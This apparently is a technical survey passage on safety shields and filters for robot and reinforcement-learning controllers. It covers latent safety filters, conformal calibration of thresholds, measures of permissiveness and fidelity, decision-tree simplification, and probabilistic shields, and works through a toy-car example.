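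A robot that works from camera images has no list of gaps and speeds. It often uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. An encoder first turns each image into a short list of numbers called a latent. A latent safety filter is a shield that takes the latent as input. Different physical states can have the same latent, so the encoder groups states much as a grid does, but nobody has chosen the groups with safety in mind. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed by experiment that such filters can become unsafe when the latent lacks the variables on which safety depends.

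No later component can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system that has one visible and one hidden variable. The visible variable stays at 0. The hidden one also stays at 0 if it starts there, but if it starts even slightly higher it grows exponentially and the system becomes less safe. Both cases always produce the same latent and the same commands, so a monitor that reads only these gives the same output for the safe case and the unsafe one. The world model also predicts the latent perfectly, so checking its accuracy doesn't expose the danger. If the hidden variable instead shrinks towards zero, a filter can be safe with an extra margin, which must cover the "fiber defect", meaning how much less safe one state can be than another with the same latent.

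### The least that a filter must refuse

Computing the fiber defect requires knowing the true state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, instead measure how much conservatism an encoder causes, using recorded transitions labeled by whether the action turned out to be safe. They call an unsafe transition a hazard. They group similar latents and similar actions into cells, because two images almost never have exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

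They prove a lower bound for filters that decide cell by cell: to keep out all the recorded hazards, such a filter has to turn away a share of the safe transitions no smaller than the overlap. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. Whenever b_j is at least 1, the filter must refuse the whole cell, including its a_j safe transitions. The refused share of safe transitions is therefore at least

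(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly the cells with a hazard accepts no recorded hazard and refuses exactly this share, so no higher lower bound is possible.

For the toy car, the record is the 120 state-action pairs in the safe region. A coarser description divides the gaps into two groups, "at least 6" and "below 6", with one decision per action in each group.

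| Cell | Safe pairs | Hazards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at least 6, each of the three actions | 20 | 0 | Accept |
| Gap below 6, brake | 20 | 0 | Accept |
| Gap below 6, hold | 14 | 6 | Refuse |
| Gap below 6, accelerate | 8 | 12 | Refuse |

The filter must block 22 of the 102 safe pairs, so the overlap is 21.6%. This filter is the same as the 3-node rule from earlier, so no safe rule with these cells can permit more pairs than that rule does.

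Guaranteeing safety can remove far more pairs than the bound. With two gaps per cell and separate speeds, the overlap is 4 of 102 pairs (3.9%), but the controller computed on those cells loses 12 (11.8%). The overlap is calculated using the true outcome of each action as its label, whereas the elimination has to work out the outcomes from the cells.

The overlap also depends on the record and on the size of the cells. If cells are so small that each contains one transition, the overlap is zero, but the filter does not generalize to new transitions. Comparing encoders is therefore meaningful only if they use the same data and a similar number of cells.

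### Setting the threshold by calibration

A filter that makes one decision per cell is too crude for most uses. Mootz and colleagues instead deploy a trained classifier that gives each proposed action a danger score and can separate safe from unsafe actions within a cell. If an action's score reaches a threshold, the filter replaces it with a backup, in this case braking.

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the filter accepts a hazard with at most a chosen probability δ. In their main test, δ is 2%:

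1. Train the encoder and the classifier, then leave them unchanged.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in the training. The test uses 598, each from a different run.
3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Here 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, so k is 11.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the 11th lowest score is then at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. This bound holds for any classifier, but a bad one will refuse more safe actions.

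The guarantee assumes that the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This holds, for example, when all of them are independent draws from one distribution. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so a filter built from one particular set can do worse. Refusing an action is safe only if the backup action works, and the proof assumes that the system is deterministic and starts in a state from which the backup can avoid a failure.

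### Three encoders compared

Mootz and colleagues tested three designs on a simulated ball that moves through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking after it, brings the ball into contact with the block or a wall.

The first design uses the latent of an ordinary world model, trained without the safety labels. The second trains the world model to predict the labels too. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder only on the labels. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into 9. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

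| | World model | Trained with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the separate encoder's filter rejects about half as many safe actions as the other two. The ranking of the encoders depends little on the number of groups. With 200 groups instead of 100, the overlaps are 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%.

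The first two designs have a serious weakness that does not show up in the average. Their filters accept few hazards overall because most hazards involve walls, and the filters can predict those hazards from the ball's position and speed. They accept a much larger share of the hazards caused by the block, because their latents contain almost no information about it. The calibration bound does not apply to each kind of hazard separately.

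The refusal rate also depends on how easily the classifier can use the information it gets. Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full state, including the exact position of the block. Its filter refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that an encoder has discarded information, so the overlap and the scene pairs are useful additional tests.

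The researchers then let a planner steer the ball to a goal under each filter. The first two columns count only runs in which the block did not cut off the goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Runs that hit a wall | Runs that hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Trained with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
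| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It still hit walls more often than with the other two filters, which stopped the ball in most runs. The calibration bound does not apply to these results, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, not from a planner. The test also used only one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier here, trained together with the encoder.

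## How should a fidelity threshold be defined and set?

Smaller trees, coarser grids and weaker encoders all remove safe actions. To limit how many safe actions a simpler controller loses, a designer needs a measure of permissiveness and a minimum value for it. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

### Measures of permissiveness

The simplest comparison, which needs no numbers, counts one controller as at least as permissive as another if it permits everything the other permits. Corsi and colleagues use this comparison to define the maximally permissive controller. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for games in which both players move at once.

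Inclusion is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of controllers unranked. For example, neither of the two 7-node trees for the toy car contains the other. One has 92 permitted pairs, and the other, which a greedy program builds, has 91. Only the 92-pair tree lets the car accelerate at gap 3 and speed 1, and only the 91-pair tree lets it accelerate from rest at gap 1.

Counting permitted pairs favours the 92-pair tree, but it treats all pairs as equally useful. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) lets the designer set a penalty for blocking each action in each state, so that some actions can matter more than others. If every penalty is 1, the 92-pair tree scores 28 on the 120 pairs in the safe region and the 91-pair tree scores 29. But a car that cannot accelerate from rest cannot start. If the penalty for blocking that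 action is raised to 10, the scores become 55 and 38, and the 91-pair tree has the lower total. Dräger and colleagues stress that penalties are for comparing controllers, and that a total need not mean anything by itself.

A static penalty adds up the penalties for blocked actions over all states. A dynamic penalty is the expected sum along a run, so blocking an action in a state that the system seldom enters adds little to the total. How often the system enters each state depends on how the agent and the environment behave, so the dynamic penalty assumes the worst behaviour that the controller permits.

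When states are weighted by visits, the share of safe actions that the 3-node rule keeps can be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on the trips. The rule keeps every safe action if the car spends all its time on the open road, at gaps of 6 or more, but only one in three if the car waits at rest at gap 5.

Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use the long-run average penalty per step. They chose a numerical measure because a parity game may have no most permissive strategy when strategies are compared by inclusion, and they prove that a strategy with the lowest average penalty always exists. However, penalties that stop after finitely many steps don't affect a long-run average. The toy car never reverses, so every run ends with it standing still. A controller that permits every safe action at speed 0 but only braking at higher speeds therefore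 has the same long-run average as the exact controller, although it permits only 61 of the 102 safe pairs.

The last common measure is the intervention rate, the share of steps at which a shield replaces the agent's action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as changing only the actions it does not allow, so the rate depends on the agent as well as the shield. An agent that always brakes at gaps below 6 triggers neither the 3-node rule nor the exact controller, so both have an intervention rate of zero. Heck and colleagues build shields that change as few of the choices in a recorded log as possible. Using a log makes the comparison repeatable, but the result may not hold for an agent that behaves differently.

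### Fidelity counts one kind of error

Research on shields has no standard definition of a fidelity threshold. The closest setting is a limit that Dräger and colleagues place on the total penalty. The definition used here starts from E, the set of state-action pairs that the exact controller permits, and C, the set that the simpler controller permits in the safe region:

fidelity = |C ∩ E| / |E|.

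The fidelity threshold is the lowest value of this fraction that a user accepts in exchange for a simpler controller.

Machine-learning researchers call this fraction recall. Recall doesn't measure unsafe permissions, so a controller that permits everything has a recall of 100%. The definition is therefore useful only for conservative approximations, where C lies inside E and so fidelity is |C| / |E|.

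With that restriction, a fidelity threshold is a limit on the static penalty, expressed in different units. Suppose each blocked pair adds 1 to the penalty. The car's exact controller has a penalty of 18, because it blocks the 18 unsafe pairs in the safe region. Requiring a fidelity of at least 90% allows up to 10.2 more, which sets the limit at 28.2. The 92-pair tree has a penalty of 28, just within that limit.

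In explainable AI, the study of how to make opaque models' decisions understandable, fidelity usually means agreement with the original model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of examples on which an extracted tree and the original model give the same yes-or-no answer, and also defines a version that weights the examples by their probability. Neither version distinguishes a wrong "yes" from a wrong "no".

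*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this kind of comparison as common but also lists a variant that suits shields better. When one class is much larger than the other, some researchers compute fidelity separately for each. For a shield, the classes are "permitted" and "forbidden". The forbidden class must score 100%, and the permitted class's score is the fidelity defined above.

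A threshold on plain agreement can approve a dangerous controller. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents a tool that marks an extracted rule green if its fidelity is above 80%. For the car, the rule "permit everything" has 85% agreement, so the tool would mark it green.

Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Cohen's κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a κ of at least 0.8, among other tests, to accept a simple rule as a faithful substitute for a model. "Permit everything" has a κ of 0 and fails this threshold. But a controller whose only error is to permit accelerating at gap 5 and speed 2 passes with a κ of 0.97, although it can crash the car. The 92-pair tree is safe but fails with a κ of 0.73.

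Ozaki and colleagues also derive how many examples are enough to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that agreement exceeds a chosen level. Such sampling could estimate how many safe actions a very large shield keeps, but it cannot show that the shield permits no unsafe actions, because the small share of disagreements may include some.

### Choosing a controller from the curve

Tuning keeps zero unsafe permissions as a fixed condition and takes four steps:

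1. Compute the exact controller for the chosen model and safety property.
2. Build conservative trees of increasing size.
3. Calculate each tree's fidelity and plot it against the tree's size.
4. Choose the smallest tree that reaches the threshold.

For the car, the table gives the highest fidelity a tree of each size can reach if each test compares the gap or the speed with a number. The last column leaves out gap 0, where moving forward would be a crash.

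| Nodes | Permitted pairs | Fidelity | Gaps at which a car at rest cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39.2% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 78.4% | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 86 | 84.3% | 1 to 5 |
| 7 | 92 | 90.2% | 1 and 2 |
| 9 | 96 | 94.1% | 1 and 2 |
| 11 | 98 | 96.1% | None |
| 13 | 100 | 98.0% | None |
| 15 | 101 | 99.0% | None |
| 17 | 102 | 100% | None |

A threshold of 80% selects the tree with 5 nodes, 90% selects 7 nodes and 95% selects 11. The first test restores 40 pairs, while each of the last four restores only one or two. Different trees with 11 nodes tie at 98 pairs, so they have the same fidelity. The one in the table always lets the car start, but another leaves it stuck at gaps 1 and 2.

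For a large controller, nobody can compute the best tree of each size, so the curve also depends on the method that builds the trees. Safe pruning, which merges neighbouring leaves of the exact tree, reaches 84.3% at 7 nodes and 90.2% at 11, so a 90% threshold selects 11 nodes instead of 7. A low curve may mean that the safety boundary is complicated, or only that the method used poor tests.

Nothing in the definition is a reason to prefer a threshold of 90% over 80%. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the question by keeping fidelity at 100%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* varies two of its own arbitrary limits and recounts how many rules pass. A designer can similarly try several fidelity thresholds for a shield and list the size each one selects. If 89% and 91% lead to very different controllers, the designer needs a better reason to choose 90% than that it is a round number.

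### What an average hides

Although the 3-node rule keeps 78.4% of the safe pairs, it prevents a car at rest at gap 5 from ever moving again. The rule keeps every safe pair on the open road but only 20 of 42 near the wall.

The average also depends on how much open road the model includes. Raising the maximum gap to 100 would add 90 gaps with 12 safe pairs each, and the 3-node rule would keep all 1,080 of those pairs. Its fidelity would rise to 1,160 of 1,182 pairs, or 98.1%, although the car would still get stuck in the same places. Fidelity figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of states.

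With a minimum for each state, actions kept on the open road cannot offset losses in other states. Under the 3-node rule, the worst states keep one safe action in three. If the designer requires every state to keep at least half of its safe actions, the smallest tree that meets the requirement has 7 nodes and 90 pairs. It permits every action at gaps of 6 or more. At gaps of 1 to 5, it permits braking and holding if the speed is 0 or 1. In all other states, it permits only braking.

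The car still cannot start from rest at gap 5. It may now brake or hold, but both leave it standing. A minimum per state limits how few actions can remain, regardless of what they do.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied neural networks that predict numbers and found that simple models that closely matched a network's output sometimes predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on it. Closeness to the original was a poor guide to success at the task, as it is for a shield that matches the exact controller everywhere except where the car needs to start.

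### Functions that must stay possible

A designer can instead list what the system must still be able to do. SMOF, a framework for building safety monitors for robots, began with the very strict requirement that every non-catastrophic state stay reachable from every other non-catastrophic state. The toy car fails this requirement even under its exact controller, because the car cannot reverse.

A 2018 extension of SMOF lets the designer name essential functions. Each function is a set of states, such as "moving at cruising speed", and the monitor must always leave some way of reaching that set. In one example, a factory robot has an arm on a moving platform, and the arm must not be extended when the platform moves fast. Under the original requirement, SMOF found one acceptable monitor, which brakes the platform and blocks the arm. When the designers required only that the robot could always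 return to cruising, moving slowly, extending the arm and folding it, SMOF found a second monitor, which only brakes and so never interferes with the arm.

Another rule forbids the robot from tilting a box it is holding. SMOF found no monitor for this rule until the designers replaced the strict requirement with a list of required functions. They could not have exempted all states close to danger instead, because a robot may need to enter such states to do its job. For example, a different robot that measures the brightness of runway lights has to move very close to them.

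When no monitor can preserve every function on the list, the designer can weaken a function, require it only from the starting state, or drop it. In one case, a robot had to stay out of a prohibited zone, and the monitor could intervene only by stopping it completely. Once the monitor had stopped the robot near the zone, the robot could not move again. The designers accepted this loss and left it to an operator to continue the mission.

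For the toy car, the list could have one entry, that the car can still park at the wall from every safe state. The tree must then let the car accelerate at gap 1 and speed 0. Accelerating is unsafe at gap 0 and at gap 1 and speed 1, so the tree must separate the state at gap 1 and speed 0 from both. That takes two tests, and the smallest suitable tree has 5 nodes. It permits every safe action at speed 0 and only braking at other speeds.

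This 5-node tree lets the car park from every starting point, although its fidelity is only 59.8%. The 9-node tree in the table has a fidelity of 94.1%, but there are starting points from which it prevents the car from parking. However, the 5-node tree makes the car stop after every unit of distance, so parking from rest at gap 10 takes 20 steps, compared with 7 under the exact controller.

A list of functions and a fidelity threshold therefore work best together. Requiring the parking function and a fidelity of at least 85% selects the 91-pair tree, which has 7 nodes and also parks the car from gap 10 in 7 steps. With a 90% threshold, the smallest tree that preserves the parking function has 9 nodes and 95 pairs. A 90% threshold alone would have selected the 92-pair tree, which leaves a car at rest at gap 2 stuck.

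### Tuning by lost value

The tool of Kinská and colleagues, dtControl 2+ε, also lets a user exchange precision for a smaller tree, but it limits a different quantity. It works on Markov decision processes, which are models that give the probability of each next state after each action. The user chooses an objective, such as reaching a goal, and the largest acceptable loss, ε. If V is the best value that any controller can achieve from the starting state, the tool looks for a small tree T whose value V_T satisfies

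|V_T − V| ≤ ε.

For a goal, the value is the probability of reaching it. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. It uses Storm, a program that computes probabilities from a model, to find V and an optimal controller.
2. It lists acceptable actions for each state, then removes the states where the choice matters little or not at all. These include states that the system never reaches, states where every action is equally good, and states where even the worst behaviour costs no more than ε.
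3. It grows a tree and stops splitting a group of states once they largely agree. A weighted vote then decides the leaf's action. Each state votes for its acceptable actions, and its weight can depend on how often simulated runs visit it or on how much a mistake there would cost.
4. Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool demands more agreement before it stops splitting, and builds the tree again. By the sixth attempt at the latest, it demands complete agreement.
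5. If the tree has fewer than 50 nodes, the tool tries replacing each test that leads to two leaves with a single leaf. It computes the value of every candidate, keeps the one that loses least, and repeats until any further replacement would exceed ε.

The winning action in step 3 may be bad for some states in the leaf, but the check in step 4 limits the damage because it measures the total loss from all the bad choices.

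Kinská and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each time it moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. dtControl 2, an older version of the tool, needs 33 nodes to represent an optimal controller. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces this to 21 nodes without loss. With ε = 0.001, 5 nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. This route is slightly worse than the optimal one because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

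They then tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, using the smallest tree from 12 configurations for each. This tree was smaller than dtControl 2's on every benchmark, and more than 100 times smaller on 12 of them. The strongest competitor was dtNESt, which repeatedly shrinks parts of a tree by exhaustive search. On 23 benchmarks, the new trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's.

With ε = 0, the tool produced 15 trees of at most 15 nodes, the size that Kinská and colleagues consider explainable. With ε = 0.000001 it produced 28 such trees, and with ε = 0.01 it produced 30, of which 18 had a single node. Part of the increase from 15 to 28 may be because numerical instability prevented the tool from handling some benchmarks at ε = 0.

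Three case studies help to explain the large reductions:

| Benchmark | Nodes, dtControl 2 | Nodes, dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|
| Five processes sharing a resource | 171,373 | 1 |
| Two stations sharing a bus | 125 | 5 at ε = 0.000001, 3 at ε = 0.01 |
| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | No decisions needed |

In the token benchmark, the processes should end up with exactly one token among them. They do so with probability 1 whichever process moves next, so dtControl 2 used 1,317 nodes to record choices that make no difference. The first benchmark is similar, because every reachable state already has the best possible value. The bus benchmark is the only one where the tree shrinks as the allowed loss grows.

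When Kinská and colleagues switched off most of the removal of irrelevant states, the trees before pruning became, on average, 2.1 to 3.4 times as large. Without early stopping, they became only 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. Much of the reduction in tree size therefore comes from recognising which decisions matter, and a tool for shields could use some of the same tests.

### Lost value is not lost freedom

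For a safety objective, the value is the probability of never reaching a bad state, so ε is the extra risk that the user accepts. If the best controller is completely safe and ε is 0.01, the simplified tree may fail in 1% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is about 63%. By contrast, a fidelity threshold of 99% adds no risk, because the controller loses only safe actions.

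A controller can also fully satisfy one setting and score poorly on the other. For the toy car, a single-leaf tree that always brakes loses no value, so it satisfies ε = 0, but its fidelity is only 39.2%. The trees that dtControl 2+ε produces also have one action in each leaf, so they are no use as shields for a learning agent.

Users might mistake the risk threshold in other shields for a fidelity threshold. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares each action with the safest one available, and a higher threshold makes the shield stricter. It also mentions a fixed limit on the probability of a violation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit, so a higher threshold makes the shield more permissive. Both kinds of threshold determine which actions count as safe enough. A fidelity threshold applies afterwards, to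 how many of those actions a simpler shield keeps.

Accepting more risk can allow a controller to permit more actions, so risk and permissiveness are easy to confuse. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can take a safe path to a factory or a risky one, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. The certificate gives each state an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the robot must choose so that the limit does not rise on average. If the limit at the start of the paths is 0.25, the robot may take the risky path up to half the time, but if the limit is 0, it must always take the safe path.

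Baier and colleagues score a state's permissiveness as one minus the amount by which its worst action would raise the limit. The risky path leads to an average limit of 0.5, so the score is 1 − (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.75 for the first certificate and 1 − (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 for the second. Their program maximises the sum of these scores over all states, or only over the states where flexibility matters most. It also caps the total risk, because a certificate with a limit of 1 everywhere would get a perfect score but guarantee nothing.

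A designer should settle the risk threshold, and everything else in the model that determines which actions are safe, before setting the fidelity threshold. Any later change alters the exact controller, against which fidelity is measured. The toy car model has no probabilities, but changing its road from dry to wet has the same effect. The exact controller permits 102 pairs on the dry road and 84 on the wet road. The wet-road controller therefore has 100% fidelity measured against itself, but only 82.4% measured against the dry-road controller. With the dry-road controller as the baseline, a 90% threshold would reject it in favour of a controller that can crash on a wet road.

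## Does the trade-off change when safety is only probable?

So far the toy car has had perfect brakes. Suppose instead that each attempt to brake independently fails with probability 1%, leaving the speed unchanged. A controller that must rule out every crash must allow for the brakes never working again, so it treats every state in which the car is moving as unsafe. The safe region shrinks from 40 states to the 11 in which the car stands still. The exact controller now never lets the car start moving, and it permits 22 state-action pairs instead of 102.

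A controller that allows no risk may forbid an action even when its risk is tiny. Suppose a car's brakes fail with a probability of 1% at each step. If the car is at rest at gap 10, accelerates, and then brakes at every step, it crashes only if the brakes fail ten times in a row, which has a probability of 10^−20. From gap 2, two failures in a row cause a crash (0.01%), and from gap 1, a single failure does (1%). A risk threshold, the highest probability of a violation that a user accepts, lets a controller treat these cases differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a taxi whose probability of a collision must stay within 0.5%, and adds that a policy with no risk at all may not exist.

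### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues introduced the δ-shield, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state:

1. For each action, compute the lowest probability of a violation that any later behaviour can achieve.
2. In each state, find the lowest of these risks.
3. Permit an action if δ times its risk is no more than that lowest risk.

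With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. The shield always permits the safest action, so it is non-blocking. The user can change δ while the system runs, for example by lowering it when the agent stops making progress.

The ratio is useless when the safest action has no risk. A car at rest can hold without risk, so for any δ above 0 the shield forbids it from starting, even at gap 10. Heck and colleagues therefore also test an additive version, which limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. With an allowance of 0.1 percentage points, the car may start at gaps of 2 or more but not at gap 1.

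Both versions evaluate each step separately and assume the safest possible behaviour afterwards, so steps that are acceptable individually can together create an unacceptable risk. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can take a harmless action or a risky one that has a 10% probability of causing a violation. In the last, the probability of a violation is 10% whatever the agent does.

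Suppose the risk threshold is 20%. Taking one risky action and then behaving safely gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, compared with 10% for the harmless action. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits the risky action in both stages, because half of 19% is less than 10%. But an agent that takes it both times has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds the threshold. With ten risky stages instead of two, the risk would be 69%, and the shield would still permit the risky action in every stage.

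Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered assuming the worst later behaviour instead, but that shield may be too restrictive or permit no action at all. They also count the risk over only a limited number of steps, because the probability of a violation in the long run is often 1. In Pac-Man with one ghost, a shield that looked ten steps ahead raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded.

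### Why no shield permits every safe policy

A better rule than the δ-shield can keep the total risk within the threshold, but in some decision problems it must also correct agents that would have stayed within the threshold anyway. Heck and colleagues consider two requirements. Every policy (an agent's complete rule for choosing actions) must stay within the threshold once the shield has corrected it, and the shield must never change a policy that already stays within it. The exact controller meets both requirements when the threshold is 0. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which no shield can meet both.

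In an example with a threshold of 50%, the system moves from its starting state to one of two junctions with equal probability. At each junction, the agent can wait, which is harmless, or go, which always causes a crash.

| Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Probability of a crash | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0% | Yes |
| Go | Wait | 50% | Yes |
| Wait | Go | 50% | Yes |
| Go | Go | 100% | No |

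The shield must permit "go" at junction 1 because the second policy is acceptable, and at junction 2 because the third is acceptable. But then it also permits the fourth policy, which always crashes.

Merging fails here as it did in the example of the fork with hidden information, but this time the shield has access to the exact state and the full history. The probability of a crash depends on both branches, but each run follows only one, so the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the junction that the run did not reach.

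### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about how the agent would have behaved on the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the added risk. At each step, it takes the increase in the lowest achievable risk caused by the agent's choice, multiplies it by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to the total. It permits a choice as long as the total does not exceed the threshold minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

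The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other branches. To assess a risky choice, it adds up how much safer the agent's choices, including this one, are than the worst possible ones. It then subtracts this total from the highest possible risk at the start, and permits the choice only if the result is no greater than the threshold.

In the three-stage example, the lowest achievable risk is 10% and the highest possible is 27.1%. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risky action. The optimistic shield permits the coin toss because it adds 4.5 percentage points of risk, and this shield allows up to 10. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it is only 4.05 points safer than the worst choice, and 7.1 are required.

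The optimistic shield never changes an acceptable policy, but it can exceed the threshold. The pessimistic shield always keeps to the threshold, but it blocks some acceptable policies. A saturated shield lies between them. It keeps to the threshold, but permitting even one more policy would make it exceed the threshold.

| Shield | "Go" at junction 1 | "Go" at junction 2 | Highest probability of a crash |
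|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated, first version | Permitted | Blocked | 50% |
| Saturated, second version | Blocked | Permitted | 50% |
| Optimistic | Permitted | Permitted | 100% |

There are infinitely many other saturated shields for this problem, because an agent can choose at random. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent go with probability up to p at junction 1 and up to 1 − p at junction 2. The highest probability of a crash is 50% for every p. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes a complete one.

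### Building a shield from past behaviour

They do show how to approach a saturated shield using a log of an agent's choices:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the highest risk that any policy could cause if the shield also permitted this choice and the ones leading to it.
4. Keep the addition if that risk is within the threshold. Otherwise discard it.

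The order of the log matters because early additions use up the risk that later ones would need. In the junction problem, whichever "go" comes first uses the whole threshold.

An online version can start without a log. It records each episode and extends the shield before the next one, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it later. The shield must not change during an episode. If it did, it would permit "go" at whichever junction the agent reached, so an agent that always chose "go" would always crash.

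Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must save battery power, and drone deliveries on a small and a large map. The table covers agents that pursue reward and ignore safety, with a threshold of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permits. "Classical" is the shield that permits only the safest actions. The log contained a million steps.

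| Shield | Corridor | Battery | Small map | Large map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5%, all | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 76.7% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 12.5%, 73.5% | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 13.9%, 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 12.5%, all | 16.5%, all | 24.2%, all | 58.6%, 96.7% |
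| Online | 12.5%, 93.6% | 6.2%, 87.0% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 19.7%, 73.3% |
| From a log | 12.5%, 96.8% | 9.7%, 90.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 20.0%, 74.3% |
| From a log, no memory | 12.5%, 73.5% | 15.5%, 92.4% | 5.4%, 23.9% | 0%, 16.0% |

The corridor shows how restrictive absolute safety can be. The classical shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices, even though the agent's own risk of 12.5% was already within the threshold. The pessimistic shield was no better, although its user had accepted a risk of 20%. The shield built from a log permitted almost every choice.

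The additive δ-shield often behaved either like no shield or like the classical one. On the large map, it did better than every shield with a guarantee, permitting 91.5% of the choices at a risk of 13.9%. But with the threshold set at 5%, an agent that chose at random on the same map had a risk of 10.1%. The risks for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which probably explains why the optimistic shield's risk for the battery is so much lower than the risk without a shield.

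A strict risk threshold restores few choices. In the corridor, the shield built from a log permits 2.0% of the choices at a threshold of 5%, 20.2% at 10% and 96.8% at 20%. The share of permitted choices can therefore change abruptly with the threshold, so a designer should try several values before simplifying the shield.

This freedom requires more memory. The classical shield added between 1 and 11 MB, while the online and log-based shields added between 40 and 432 MB. Even in the corridor, which has only 15 states, these shields needed at least 40 MB because they store histories as well as states. The optimistic and pessimistic shields stayed at about 10 MB or less because they only need a running total.

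A shield without memory makes one decision per state, whatever happened before. For the battery, removing memory reduced the log-based shield from 391 to 27 MB and even permitted slightly more choices, because each decision applied to many histories. On the large map, it saved only 10 of 126 MB, and the shield permitted no more choices than the classical one.

### What survives of the subset lemma

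The subset lemma still holds if every policy the original controller permits keeps the risk within the threshold. Dräger and colleagues call such a controller sound. If a simpler controller always permits at least one action, and only actions that the sound one also permits, then any policy that follows the simpler controller also follows the sound one, so the policy's risk is within the threshold. If the controllers use memory, the comparison has to hold for every history instead of every state.

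In the example of the car with unreliable brakes, the 5-node tree that lets the car park also lets it accelerate from rest at gaps of 1 or more, but permits only braking once it is moving. If the car starts at rest, it never exceeds speed 1, and it can crash only if the brakes fail at gap 0. It gets one attempt to brake there, so its risk is at most 1% under every policy the tree permits. If a simpler controller also forbids accelerating from rest at gap 1, the lemma guarantees that the risk stays within 1%, and it falls to 0.01% because the brakes have to fail twice in a row to cause a crash.

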